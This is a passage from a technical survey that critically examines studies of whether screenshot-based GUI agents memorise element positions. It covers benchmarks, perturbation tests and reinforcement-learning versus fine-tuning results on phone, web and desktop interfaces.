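In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) looked at where agents tap when AndroidWorld's tasks are run on phones with altered display density, text size, theme or orientation. The agents worked from screenshots and answered with coordinates, and their developers had trained them by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

When the layout changed, the agents often tapped where the element would have been on the standard phone, saw no effect and tapped the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times. Liu, Da and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned to associate screen regions with certain functions. An agent that has memorised positions should behave this way, but B-MoCA's results don't show this behaviour directly.

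A more compact display cut the average success rate of six agents from 59.4% to 12.5%. These figures are rough because each agent attempted each task only once, and most of the rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests there were about eight tasks. The compact setting also scaled the screen size by a factor of 0.94. If the test software kept using the old size to convert an agent's coordinates, the agent's taps would miss regardless of what it had learned.

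Other drops need a different explanation. One agent with 32 billion parameters did much worse under a dark theme, which doesn't move any elements. A smaller agent from the same family improved under the dark theme, though this comes from a different mix of results that also covers few tasks.

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent set-ups on several versions of the same 20 tasks, with screenshots as the only input. Average success was 19.4% on the ordinary phone and with a dark theme, but 11.1% on a tablet held sideways. Gong and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on phone layouts. The tablet result fits that explanation, though a wide screen may also require different steps. With only 20 tasks, one task changes an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points. The Chinese version translates only the instruction, so its results can't be compared with those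 from B-MoCA's Korean phones, where the labels changed.

Tests that change one setting at a time can also mislead. *OpenApps* (2025) tested the agent UI-TARS at three screen resolutions. Higher resolution usually helped, but with a dark theme it lowered success significantly. An agent that passes separate tests for theme and resolution could therefore still fail on a phone where both are different. The effect of a German interface depended on the model, and some agents did better with it.

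Two people's phones differ in more than their settings. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness studies mostly use artificial or temporary changes, and have neglected the lasting differences that build up as people personalise their applications. B-MoCA's icon layouts do persist, but Lee and colleagues placed the icons at random, which real owners probably don't do.

*AndroidReality* and *VenusBench-Mobile* both test finished agents, so neither repeats B-MoCA's comparison of training on few and many configurations. Liu, Da and colleagues added a checking step to one agent without retraining it. Before each action, the same model checks for signs of trouble, such as a tap that it keeps repeating without effect, and if it finds any, it has to try another target or route. This reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 under altered conditions, which included pop-ups and delays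 as well as changed displays, and from 44 to 35 on the standard phone, where no element had moved. The checking step therefore seems to help agents recover from mistakes in general, which Llama-3 failed to do in B-MoCA, but it does not remove any memorised positions.

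## GUI-Perturbed: when augmented screenshots do not help

An agent that works from screenshots alone has no element numbers to memorise, but it can still learn where a button usually sits or how it usually looks. Training on pages that vary in both should weaken these cues. Lee and colleagues' extra phone configurations seemed to help, and UINav's altered elements seemed to help a little. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues tried a similar approach on web pages and got no improvement. They trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward, although some of the finished models they tested had also gone through reinforcement learning.

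### Place and appearance as cues

Standard grounding tests show a model each screenshot once, with one instruction. If the search box is at the top of every page, a model that always clicks near the top scores as well as one that recognises search boxes. Wang and colleagues describe a model that confused the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

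*ScreenHaystack* (2026) tests models by moving a simple, conspicuous target around the screen. Accuracy drops sharply in certain regions, so position affects whether a model finds an element. This doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut. It might do badly in a region because it saw few targets there in training, and its wrong clicks might not land on a memorised spot.

### Four versions of each page

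Wang and colleagues built their test from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on real websites that comes with archived copies of the pages. An archived page still contains its code, so software can change the page and draw it again. They chose 390 single steps and made four versions of the page for each:

- the original
- a restyled version, with a random visual theme and the buttons in a different order
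- a version zoomed out to 70%, a common browser setting
- a version with smaller text and much the same layout

After each change, the software finds the target element again and records its new location. If a page simply shrank towards its top left corner, a button at (640, 412) would move to about (448, 288), and the correct click would move with it. This is the same rule as renumbering the agent's reply along with the screen.

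Each version also comes with two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction locates the target relative to the nearest other interactive element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The model succeeds if its click lands inside the target. Each test is a single step, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

The three models have 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model for images and text. ByteDance developed UI-TARS-1.5 from it to operate software. Yang and colleagues (2025) then trained UI-TARS-1.5 further with GRPO in *GTA1*. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over answers with and without written reasoning before the click.

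| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

### Accuracy and consistency

Wang and colleagues made 12 comparisons for each visual change, one for each combination of three models, two kinds of instruction and two modes of answering. Each comparison covers 390 pairs of answers. They used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, and checks whether the change spoiled more answers than it corrected, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

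| Change | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Share of answers that flipped | Net loss of accuracy | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| Restyling and reordering | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

The net loss depends on the difference between the first two columns, and consistency depends on their sum. Restyling the pages flipped almost as many answers as zooming out, but the numbers of answers that became right and wrong were nearly equal. An average accuracy score would hide these changes, but they matter to someone who needs one particular button to work after a redesign, because a corrected answer on another page doesn't help them.

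Restyling may still cause a small loss, even though only one of its comparisons was significant. It flipped about 58 answers between right and wrong in each comparison, so losses would have to outnumber gains by about 16 for McNemar's test to be significant. That is a loss of about 4 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a true loss of 1 or 2 points.

Some of the flips may also have causes other than the changed appearance. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers flip when a model sees the same screenshot twice. They list UI-TARS-1.5 in two sets of results with slightly different counts, so its answers evidently vary between runs. Their software also writes the relational instruction after altering the page, so if reordering the buttons gives the target a new nearest neighbour, the model receives a different instruction. Answers to relational instructions did flip about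 twice as often as answers to direct ones on the restyled pages, though relational instructions are also harder to follow correctly.

### Does the zoom result show memorised positions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise absolute positions at a fixed scale. On zoomed pages, they saw models click on whatever was now in the target's old position. Memorising positions should produce this kind of error, but they don't report how many of the errors were of this kind.

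Zooming out also makes the target smaller and the text harder to read. At 70% of its width and height, a button has 49% of its area, so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. The pages with smaller text do little to separate these causes, because they shrink the text by at most 20% and leave the layout mostly unchanged.

The results on the restyled pages are some evidence against the explanation that agents memorise positions. Reordering the buttons moves some targets, and an agent that relied mainly on the old positions should lose far more answers than it gains. The actual counts were 378 lost and 320 gained. However, it is unclear how far the typical target moved, and a button that swaps places with its neighbour may still be close to its memorised position. A better test would move the target a long way without resizing it and count the clicks on the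 old position.

### Finding an element by its neighbour

Relational instructions lowered accuracy much more than any visual change did. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 91.0% to 35.0% on the same unaltered pages, and even GTA1 lost 27 points.

With a direct instruction, a model can look for the instruction's words on the screen. In "Click on the button above 'Email'", the only quoted word belongs to an element that the model should not click. A model that matches words is in the same position as the Save agent that meets a "Save" button for storing a payment card. Wang and colleagues found such matching even with direct instructions, when a model told to click the "First Name" text box clicked the words "First Name" above it. They don't report how many of the relational errors were clicks on the landmark, which would show how much word matching contributed.

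Weak spatial reasoning could produce the same errors. In one case, the model correctly named the link to the left of "Side effects" in its written reasoning but then clicked a link on the right. Writing out its reasoning did help UI-TARS-1.5, narrowing the gap between direct and relational accuracy from 63.3 points to 48.7. The image therefore contains information that the model doesn't use when it answers immediately.

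GTA1 did worse in every condition when it wrote out its reasoning. It was trained to output only coordinates and has no reasoning format of its own, so Wang and colleagues adapted a prompt from UI-TARS-1.5. The unfamiliar format or the reinforcement learning might have caused the drop.

### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

GTA1's relational accuracy is 30.8 points higher than that of UI-TARS-1.5, the model it started from. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks teaches spatial relations better than supervised training does.

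Reinforcement learning might help because its reward can match the task more closely than supervised training does. Yang and colleagues explain that supervised training usually teaches a model to name the exact centre of an element and penalises every other point, including those where a click would work. Their GRPO reward is 1 for any click inside the element and 0 for any other click, with eight attempts per instruction. This reward doesn't by itself favour content over position, though, because a memorised point inside the element also earns 1.

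GTA1 also trained on 70,000 more examples from five datasets of mobile, web and desktop screens. To clean these, Yang and colleagues ran a program that detects elements on a screenshot, then discarded examples whose recorded target didn't overlap enough with any detected element. A recorded target can be wrong if, for instance, the page was still moving when the software captured it. The improvement could come from the extra examples, the cleaning, the reward or some combination.

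The starting model also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat UI-TARS-1.5 as a product of supervised training and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They base this on the earlier UI-TARS because the training method for version 1.5 isn't public. But ByteDance Seed (2025), the research group that released UI-TARS-1.5, announced that reinforcement learning had significantly improved it. The announcement doesn't describe the training of the 7-billion-parameter version separately, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning was used on the model that Wang and colleagues tested. If it was substantial, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1 differ in the kind and amount of reinforcement learning, and the low score of 35.0% can't be attributed to supervised training alone.

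To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter would train a second copy of UI-TARS-1.5 on the same 70,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues came fairly close when they fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples from the same five datasets and saw no improvement, so the data alone evidently don't guarantee the gain. However, they used fewer examples and adjusted only a tiny part of the model, so their result can't establish whether the reward caused the gain.

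### Training on altered pages

Wang and colleagues then tested whether training on altered pages would make UI-TARS-1.5 more robust. They used the same software to generate training examples from other Mind2Web pages and kept those that passed a check by a larger model. Unlike UINav's augmentation, the altered pages change the position and look of the correct element as well as its surroundings.

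For the fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the model's weights as they are and learns a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix W by

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but its correction has only 64,000 adjustable ones. Over the whole model, Wang and colleagues trained 0.042% of the parameters, or about 3 million.

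The next table shows the results. Accuracy is for unaltered pages, averaged over direct and relational instructions. The last two columns show how many percentage points the model lost at 70% zoom.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Zoom loss, direct | Zoom loss, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UI-TARS-1.5 as released) | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 with zoom or smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
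| 6,500 with all three changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 altered, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 altered, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 from the five other datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training sets improved average accuracy, and none made the model noticeably less sensitive to zoom, even when they contained zoomed pages. Across the six fine-tuned models, the accuracy loss from zoom was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons.

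Wang and colleagues report that more data made the model worse. The decline was clearest after three passes over the larger set of 25,000 examples, when accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% on zoomed pages with direct instructions and by about 6 points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test. After a single pass, average accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of the models trained on 6,500 examples, so repetition may have done more harm than the number of examples. The larger set also had a different mix, with five restyled pages for every zoomed one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

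### Memorised alterations or too small an adapter?

Wang and colleagues argue that the adapter fitted peculiarities of the altered pages and overwrote some of what the model already knew. Some of the restyled pages don't resemble real websites, so a model could learn habits from them that are useless elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also blame the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the recorded coordinates, which it can do on the training pages without learning what "above" means.

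The alternative explanation is that an adapter this small can't learn to treat a page and its altered versions alike. Augmentation can make position an unreliable cue, but the model still has to learn to use another cue instead. Wang and colleagues partly accept this explanation, saying that a rank-8 adapter may lack the capacity to absorb the changes in layout and font size. They don't claim that other kinds of training would fail.

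The number of adjustable parameters can't be the whole problem, because UINav's entire network had 320,000, about a tenth as many as the adapter. But UINav learned its task from demonstrations with augmentation throughout, whereas the adapter had to correct what a much larger model had already learned and could change that model only in restricted ways.

Wang and colleagues did not measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the altered training pages, which would have helped to tell the explanations apart. If the model still failed on those pages, the adapter was too small or the training too short. If it did well there but failed on new pages with the same kinds of change, it had memorised the examples. They also did not train all the model's weights on the same pages, which would have tested more directly whether the adapter was too small.

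The filter could also have weakened the training. If the larger model rejected the examples it got wrong, the remaining ones would be mostly easy, and UI-TARS-1.5 may already have been able to solve them.

### A reward for spreading out the guesses

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, changed the reward rather than the screenshots. They used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on mobile, then desktop, then web screens. In a second series, they moved from ordinary to high resolution. They were concerned that rewarding accuracy on the current screens makes the model adapt too closely to those screens' coordinates and element sizes.

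For each instruction, the model makes four guesses, each a box around the element it thinks is meant. An ordinary reward compares every box with the correct one. Liu, Kang and colleagues add two terms that ignore the correct box and measure how much the guesses differ from each other. The first is the spread of their centres:

R_point = (1/N) Σᵢ |cᵢ − c̄|²

Here cᵢ is the centre of guess i, c̄ is the average of the centres, and N is the number of guesses. If all the guesses have the same centre, this term is zero.

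The second term treats each box as a Gaussian distribution, a soft-edged blob whose centre μ is the centre of the box and whose covariance matrix Σ reflects its width and height. It then takes the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap:

D(i, j) = ⅛ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) + ½ ln( det Σ̄ / √(det Σᵢ · det Σⱼ) )

where Σ̄ is the average of the two covariance matrices. The first part grows as the boxes move apart relative to their size, and the second grows as their sizes or shapes differ. R_region is the average of D over all pairs of guesses. Training uses the advantage A + 15·R_point + 0.5·R_region in place of GRPO's usual A.

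All four guesses receive the same bonus, so it can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the screen, and two guesses hit the correct button while two hit another button 0.6 away. With a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. The spread of the centres is 0.3² = 0.09, which adds 1.35 to each advantage. The hits then have an advantage of 2.35 and the misses 0.35, even before the region term is added. Both advantages are positive, so training makes all four guesses more likely.

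Randomising positions stops a memorised spot from earning reward, but this bonus doesn't, because the button stays where it is. The bonus rewards disagreement about where to click, so an agent that reads the label correctly every time earns almost no bonus, just like an agent that always clicks one memorised spot. The bonus could still help indirectly, because a model that keeps trying different places is more likely to hit the right element when the next kind of screen puts it somewhere new, and GRPO can then reinforce the hit.

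Liu, Kang and colleagues observed that the bonus and the accuracy reward tend to move in opposite directions. They also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, as GRPO often does. When they removed this penalty, accuracy on the first version of ScreenSpot fell from 81.7% to 77.1%.

### Results of the new reward

The main comparison is with GUI-G², an existing reward for the accuracy of both the centre and the area of a box. Both models were trained on the same series of datasets.

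| Test | Before training | GUI-G² reward | GUI-G² with both bonus terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 72.1% | 77.1% | 81.7% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 73.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (high-resolution professional software) | 16.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |

The bonus terms also helped when Liu, Kang and colleagues added them to a different accuracy reward, raising the ScreenSpot score from 76.1% to 78.9%. In models that had so far been fine-tuned only on mobile screens, the terms raised ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy from 66.4% to 73.6% for desktop icons and from 73.5% to 80.3% for text on web pages. These gains suggest that the models adapted less narrowly to mobile layouts.

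The reason the bonus works is less clear. The model scored 76.9% on ScreenSpot with the point term alone and 76.4% with the region term alone. Both figures are slightly below the 77.1% that GUI-G² scored without the bonus, so the gain appears only when the two terms are combined. Liu, Kang and colleagues do not explain this, and they report no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

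Their tests also change many things at once. Web pages differ from mobile screens in icons, text and element sizes as well as layout, and the benchmarks don't move an element within an otherwise unchanged page. Liu, Kang and colleagues say they have yet to study shifts such as redesigned layouts, dark mode and changes of language. Their model may rely less on fixed coordinates, or it may have explored more and become better at grounding in general.

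## AndroidWorld-Generalization: reinforcement learning tested on unseen applications

An agent that has memorised one application's layout loses that advantage in an application it has never opened. Gu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning remains in unseen applications. Their benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, divides AndroidWorld's phone tasks into training and test sets to test the three levels of generalisation described earlier: new task instances, new templates and unseen applications.

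### Contexts and splits

Gu and colleagues model the phone as a contextual Markov decision process. This is a family of Markov decision processes, each with a set of situations and a rule for what each action does in them. A context c, which can be a task instance, a template or an application, determines which process the agent faces. The environment draws c before the task begins and keeps it fixed until the task ends. If c is the calendar, the agent sees the calendar's screens, and the agent's taps create events or set reminders.

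Gu and colleagues test generalisation by splitting the contexts into two sets that don't overlap. The agent trains on one set, and its score is the average final reward on the other, without further training.

| Test | Training tasks | Test tasks | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 1,149, from 78 templates in 17 applications | 234 | templates and applications |
| New templates | 836, from 57 templates in 14 applications | 54, from 18 other templates | applications |
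| Unseen applications | 905, from 62 templates in 12 applications | 48, from 16 templates in 5 other applications | neither |

Training and test tasks have almost equal average difficulty in every split (1.68 and 1.69 for unseen applications, on a scale from 1 to 3). However, the test on unseen applications is narrow because half of its 16 templates come from one application, the recipe manager Broccoli.

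### How the agent trains

The agent starts as UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that others had fine-tuned on annotated recordings. At each step it receives the current screenshot and the history of earlier screenshots, thoughts and actions. It writes a short plan that mentions the next target, then an action such as a click at a pair of coordinates. Because it clicks by coordinates, the shortcut it could learn is to memorise positions on the screen rather than element numbers. One command opens an application by name, so the agent does not need to look for icons on the home screen.

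The agent trains with GRPO. In each training step, it attempts two tasks eight times each, with at most 20 actions per attempt, so it makes 8,000 attempts over 500 steps. In the split for unseen applications, this comes to about 130 attempts per template, which is ample for memorising where an application's buttons are.

A script checks the outcome of each attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gu and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. With Gemini, the agent improved by 11.5 percentage points on easy tasks in 400 steps, compared with 26.2 with the script, because Gemini marked failed attempts as successes.

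### The gains in percentage points

Gu and colleagues report that the agent's success rate rose by 26.1 percentage points on new instances, 15.7 on new templates and 8.3 on unseen applications, though their summary writes these gains as percentages. On new instances, the rate rose from 23.0% to 49.1%. For templates and applications, they plot the success rates as curves and give only the gains as numbers.

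The 26.1 points also come from a longer run than the other two figures. That run lasted 2,000 steps, began with easy tasks and added harder ones later. Its test covered all 116 AndroidWorld templates, including 38 that Gu and colleagues had left out of training because they produce the same task every time. Runs of 500 steps on each split allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO |
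|---|---|---|
| New instances | 21.8 points | 17.1 points |
| New templates | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Unseen applications | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

The gain on unseen applications is four more successes in 48 tasks. Even if training caused no new failures, so that the models before and after training differed on only four tasks, chance alone would make all four differences favor the same model one time in eight. PPO's identical gain makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two results are not fully independent because they share a starting model and the same 48 tasks.

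The supervised baseline in these comparisons is the model before reinforcement learning, so the gains show that reinforcement learning improved the model, but not that it did better than an equal amount of further supervised training would have. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to finding elements. Gu and colleagues added a command for answering questions, such as what is on Friday's schedule. The starting model failed every task of this type, so an agent that only learns to use the command will score higher.

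On new templates and unseen applications, test success levelled off early while training success kept rising. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the agent could also have kept learning legitimate things about its training applications that don't help in others.

Gu and colleagues looked for transferable skills in templates that the agent failed before training and completed afterwards. In one case, the agent had practised deleting recipes that contain a certain ingredient, and it later used the same search function to delete recipes by name. It could have succeeded by memorising the search button's location. Memorised locations are a less plausible explanation for another case, in which the agent had practised putting a new contact's details into the right fields and later entered an expense correctly in a different form. But Gu and colleagues matched these templates after seeing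 the results, so they would have to train again without the contact form to confirm that it taught the skill.

### A little practice in the new application

Gu and colleagues then let the trained agent practise in the five unseen applications. They generated eight new tasks for each application, from the same templates as the test, and trained for 50 more steps. Training a separate copy of the model for each application raised the overall score by a further 10.4 points, or five tasks out of 48. This gain was 6.3 points, or three tasks, larger than the gain from training one model on all five applications together.

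Besides being specialised, the separate copies had more practice on each task. Each run sampled 100 tasks over 50 steps, so a copy with eight practice tasks trained on each about 12 times, while the joint model trained on each of its 40 tasks only two or three times.

Including the earlier 8.3 points, the separate copies gained about 19 points over the starting model, close to the 21.8-point gain on new instances. The tasks in the unseen applications were therefore not much harder to learn once the agent could practise them. Practice can both teach the agent an application's menus and let it memorise locations, so the experiment can't show which of the two was missing.

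### ARPO: the same tasks again, and different ones

The contrast is sharper on desktop computers. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, which also works from screenshots and answers with coordinates, on tasks from OSWorld. ARPO is GRPO with a store of past successes. When all eight attempts at a task fail, ARPO replaces one of them with an earlier success at the same task, so that GRPO still has a difference in reward to learn from. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

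Lu and colleagues selected 128 tasks that the model could complete at least once in 16 attempts. To test generalisation, they trained on 32 of these and held back the other 96.

| Model | 32 trained tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| ARPO | 81.3% | 56.3% |

ARPO raised the number of tasks solved by twelve among the 32 used in training and by one among the 96 held out. Lu and colleagues call these groups in-domain and out-of-domain, but they split the set by task and don't mention applications. The held-out tasks may use the same applications as the training tasks, so this test is closer to Gu and colleagues' test on new templates than to their test on unseen applications.

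The test reused the training tasks unchanged, including any names and numbers to type. An agent could succeed by repeating a memorised series of clicks, so the gain of 37.5 points is weak evidence of a more general skill. The agent barely improved on held-out tasks, but this doesn't prove that it memorised clicks. It may also have had too little variety in its 32 training tasks, since Gu and colleagues trained on 836 instances of 57 templates and did see a gain on new templates. Lu and colleagues say that strong generalisation needs more diverse tasks, well-designed rewards and more computing power.

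Their main result has a similar weakness. After training on all 128 selected tasks, the model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 23.5% to 29.9%. The benchmark's 369 tasks include those 128, and the rise is equivalent to about 24 tasks, so improvement on the training tasks alone could account for all of it.

### GUI Exploration Lab: an artificial application

It is hard to change one cue at a time in real applications. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) introduces software that builds artificial applications. Each is a tree of pages, and clicking an icon leads to another page. A task is to get from one page to another, such as from page 0 to page 6. The published branching pattern implies that the application used in training has 231 pages.

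When the software builds an application, it chooses the icons, their names and their positions at random. The icons are uncommon and their names arbitrary, so that a pretrained model can't guess where they lead. But the software makes these choices only once, and all training takes place in the same application, so each icon keeps its image, name and position. The agent can memorise any of these, as STAP could when its tokens stayed fixed.

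The tree has five main branches. Two provide routes for supervised fine-tuning, two are for reinforcement learning, and one is for testing. The experiment compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** copies recorded routes. Its data also include every single step in the test branch, so only the longer routes there are new.
- **Single-turn reinforcement learning** gives the agent a recorded history and rewards its next action for the right type, place, icon name and format.
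- **Multi-turn reinforcement learning** lets the agent move through the application by itself and gives a reward of 1 if it reaches the target page.

| Training | Next action, trained branches | Next action, test branch | Reaches the page in one attempt | Reaches it within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 98.9% | 55.5% | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Single-turn | 97.6% | 63.1% | 17.2% | 22.3% |
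| Multi-turn | 67.3% | 63.3% | 17.5% | 25.2% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on the test branch. *GUI Exploration Lab* takes the multi-turn agent's low score on the trained branches as a sign that it avoided overfitting. The agent may also have learned routes that differ from the recorded ones, since its reward accepts any route that reaches the destination. Its advantage over the single-turn agent is negligible on one attempt and clearer over five.

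Single-turn reinforcement learning reached the highest reward when it started from a model trained on the supervised data for only one pass. More passes gave a better start but a lower final reward, apparently because the model's behavior had become harder to change. The Save agent similarly had difficulty unlearning number 7.

The most useful experiment for detecting shortcuts changes one property of the icons in the test branch but keeps the route between pages the same. The table gives accuracy on multi-step routes.

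| Change | Supervised | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.3% | 52.4% |
| New positions | 12.2% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| New images | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| New names | 6.8% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Extra icons that lead nowhere | 21.9% | 23.6% | 27.1% |

New images and names lowered scores the most, but this isn't a sign of a shortcut. The link between an icon and its page is arbitrary, so an agent that no longer recognises the icon has lost knowledge that it needs. Moving the icons is a better test for a shortcut because the image and the name still identify each icon. All three agents scored 30 to 35 points lower when the icons were moved, which suggests that they had partly relied on position.

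Moving the icons made almost no difference on single-step tasks, where the supervised agent scored 64.6% both before and after. An agent that clicked memorised positions should have failed on these tasks too. *GUI Exploration Lab* doesn't explain why moving the icons hurt performance only on longer routes.

The agent was then tested on 1,569 steps from real interfaces, without training on them. It got 64.06% of 971 clicks and 92.3% of 129 typing actions right, although it had never practised typing in the artificial application. These scores don't show what the agent learned from the artificial application, because there is no score for Qwen2.5-VL before this training on the same steps. That model already scored 84.0% on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find elements on real screens.

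A further experiment does have a suitable control, a version of the model that skipped the artificial application. All versions were trained on the same 24,000 examples from real interfaces. The control averaged 67.9% over eight real-world tests, while versions with earlier supervised, single-turn and multi-turn training in the artificial application averaged 70.9%, 70.9% and 72.0%. Practice in the artificial application therefore seems to help a little on real interfaces, and most of the benefit was already present after the supervised stage. On AndroidWorld, the multi-turn version completed 15.5% of tasks, compared with 12.1% for the control.

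### Controls for the three explanations

The small gain on unseen applications could mean that reinforcement learning taught the agent shortcuts. The agent may instead have lacked knowledge that any new user would lack, such as which menu contains the export function. Or the test tasks may have been harder. Applications also differ in how they label their elements, which can hinder an agent that reads the labels.

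Tasks in the five unseen applications could still be harder despite equal difficulty ratings, because the ratings reflect the number of steps and the reasoning required, not how readable an application's icons are. An experimenter could exchange the two groups of applications, training on the five and testing on some of the twelve. If the five gave small gains whether used for training or testing, they would simply be hard. An experimenter could also give the agent the same task in a different application, as *Same Tasks, Different Apps* does. This would keep the goal constant, though one application may need more steps than another.

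To test whether the agent lacks knowledge of the unseen applications, an experimenter could add a short guide to each one to the agent's prompt, explaining what the menus contain but giving no coordinates. If the agent then succeeded almost as often as it does in practised applications, that would show it had lacked information. If it did not improve, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might not have followed the guide.

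A test for shortcuts should use the applications where the agent has practised. The experimenter moves the elements, keeps everything else the same and measures how much the agent's success rate falls. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents fine-tuned on recordings. It rewrites only the specification of the interface, including the names of the actions, and uses the drop in success to measure how much the agent depends on the old surface form. A small drop suggests that the agent had learned what the actions do.

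An altered screen can also be harder for everyone, so the starting model should take the same test. The quantity of interest is the trained agent's loss minus the starting model's loss:

D = (T_original − T_altered) − (B_original − B_altered)

T is the trained agent's success rate, and B is the starting model's. If moving the elements lowers T from 50% to 30% and B from 25% to 20%, D is 20 − 5 = 15 points, the part of the loss that training introduced. The comparison becomes unreliable if the starting model succeeds so rarely that its success rate can't fall much. In that case, counting clicks on the elements' old positions would help.

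### When a memorised location is useful

Knowing that the search field is at the top right can help an agent in an application it will use again, but this knowledge becomes a shortcut once the layout changes. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, examined where an agent should keep such knowledge. They used supervised fine-tuning and, for one kind of experience, preference training, but no reinforcement learning.

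Wu and colleagues let agents practise on a simulated phone called MobileGym and extracted reusable items from the recordings. A *locator* gives the position of a named element on a screen, such as "City management" at (770, 84) in a weather application. A *procedure* is a short series of targets that recurs in a type of task. The software either fine-tuned the model on these items with low-rank adaptation, which stores them in the weights, or placed up to five relevant ones in the prompt as notes at each step.

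The experiment covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which completed between 16.7% and 21.6% of the test tasks without help. The average gains were as follows:

| Type of item | Stored in the weights | Supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Locators | 6.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Procedures | 1.0 points | 5.2 points |

Wu and colleagues explain the difference by two properties that they measured before any training. *Recurrence* is how often an item comes up again in unrelated tasks within the same application. On average, a locator recurred in 39% of such tasks and a procedure in 5%. *State-conditionality* measures how much an item depends on the exact state of the application:

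κ₀ = 1 − a_R / a_E

In this formula, a_E is how often the item still holds when the state is nearly identical, and a_R is how often it holds when the state is only similar. If an element is in the same place in 90% of near-identical states and 81% of similar ones, κ₀ is 0.10. The typical value was 0.10 for locators and 0.66 for procedures. A location is worth learning permanently because it comes up often and rarely depends on the rest of the application's state. A procedure works better as a note that appears only when it is relevant.

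Wu and colleagues tested the role of repetition by copying the material for procedures eight times before fine-tuning. The benefit of storing procedures in the weights rose by 3.5 points, but putting them in the prompt still worked slightly better on average.

Fine-tuning on locators may have raised scores by teaching the model to recognise elements in general, rather than to memorise their places. Each training example pairs a screenshot with an instruction to tap a named element, which could teach either. Shuffling the coordinates among the examples removed the benefit, but either explanation would account for this. The average scores also combine 165 templates from practised applications with 59 from unseen ones, so they do not show whether the benefit was the same in both. If fine-tuning on locators helped equally in the unseen applications, better grounding would be the more likely cause.

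Knowledge stored in an agent's weights can hurt its performance when the application changes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned agents on experience from one version of the OpenApps applications and tested them on the next version. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points compared with the untrained agent, whereas notes from the new version raised it by 3.3 points. Agents with both the outdated training and the new notes scored between 2.7 and 12.7 points lower than agents with only the notes.

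Notes also influence trained agents less. Before fine-tuning, a note changed the agent's next action in 42% of the steps that Wu and colleagues examined. After fine-tuning had stored the locators in the weights, a locator note changed the next action in only 16%. Most of those notes repeated what the model had already learned, so ignoring them did no harm. But when a new note conflicted with the old training, the agents followed the note in 52% of cases involving items that seldom recurred and in 43% of cases involving items that recurred often. A developer can replace an outdated note as soon as a button moves, but an agent with the old location in its weights may need retraining.

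## Applications with missing, different or conflicting element descriptions

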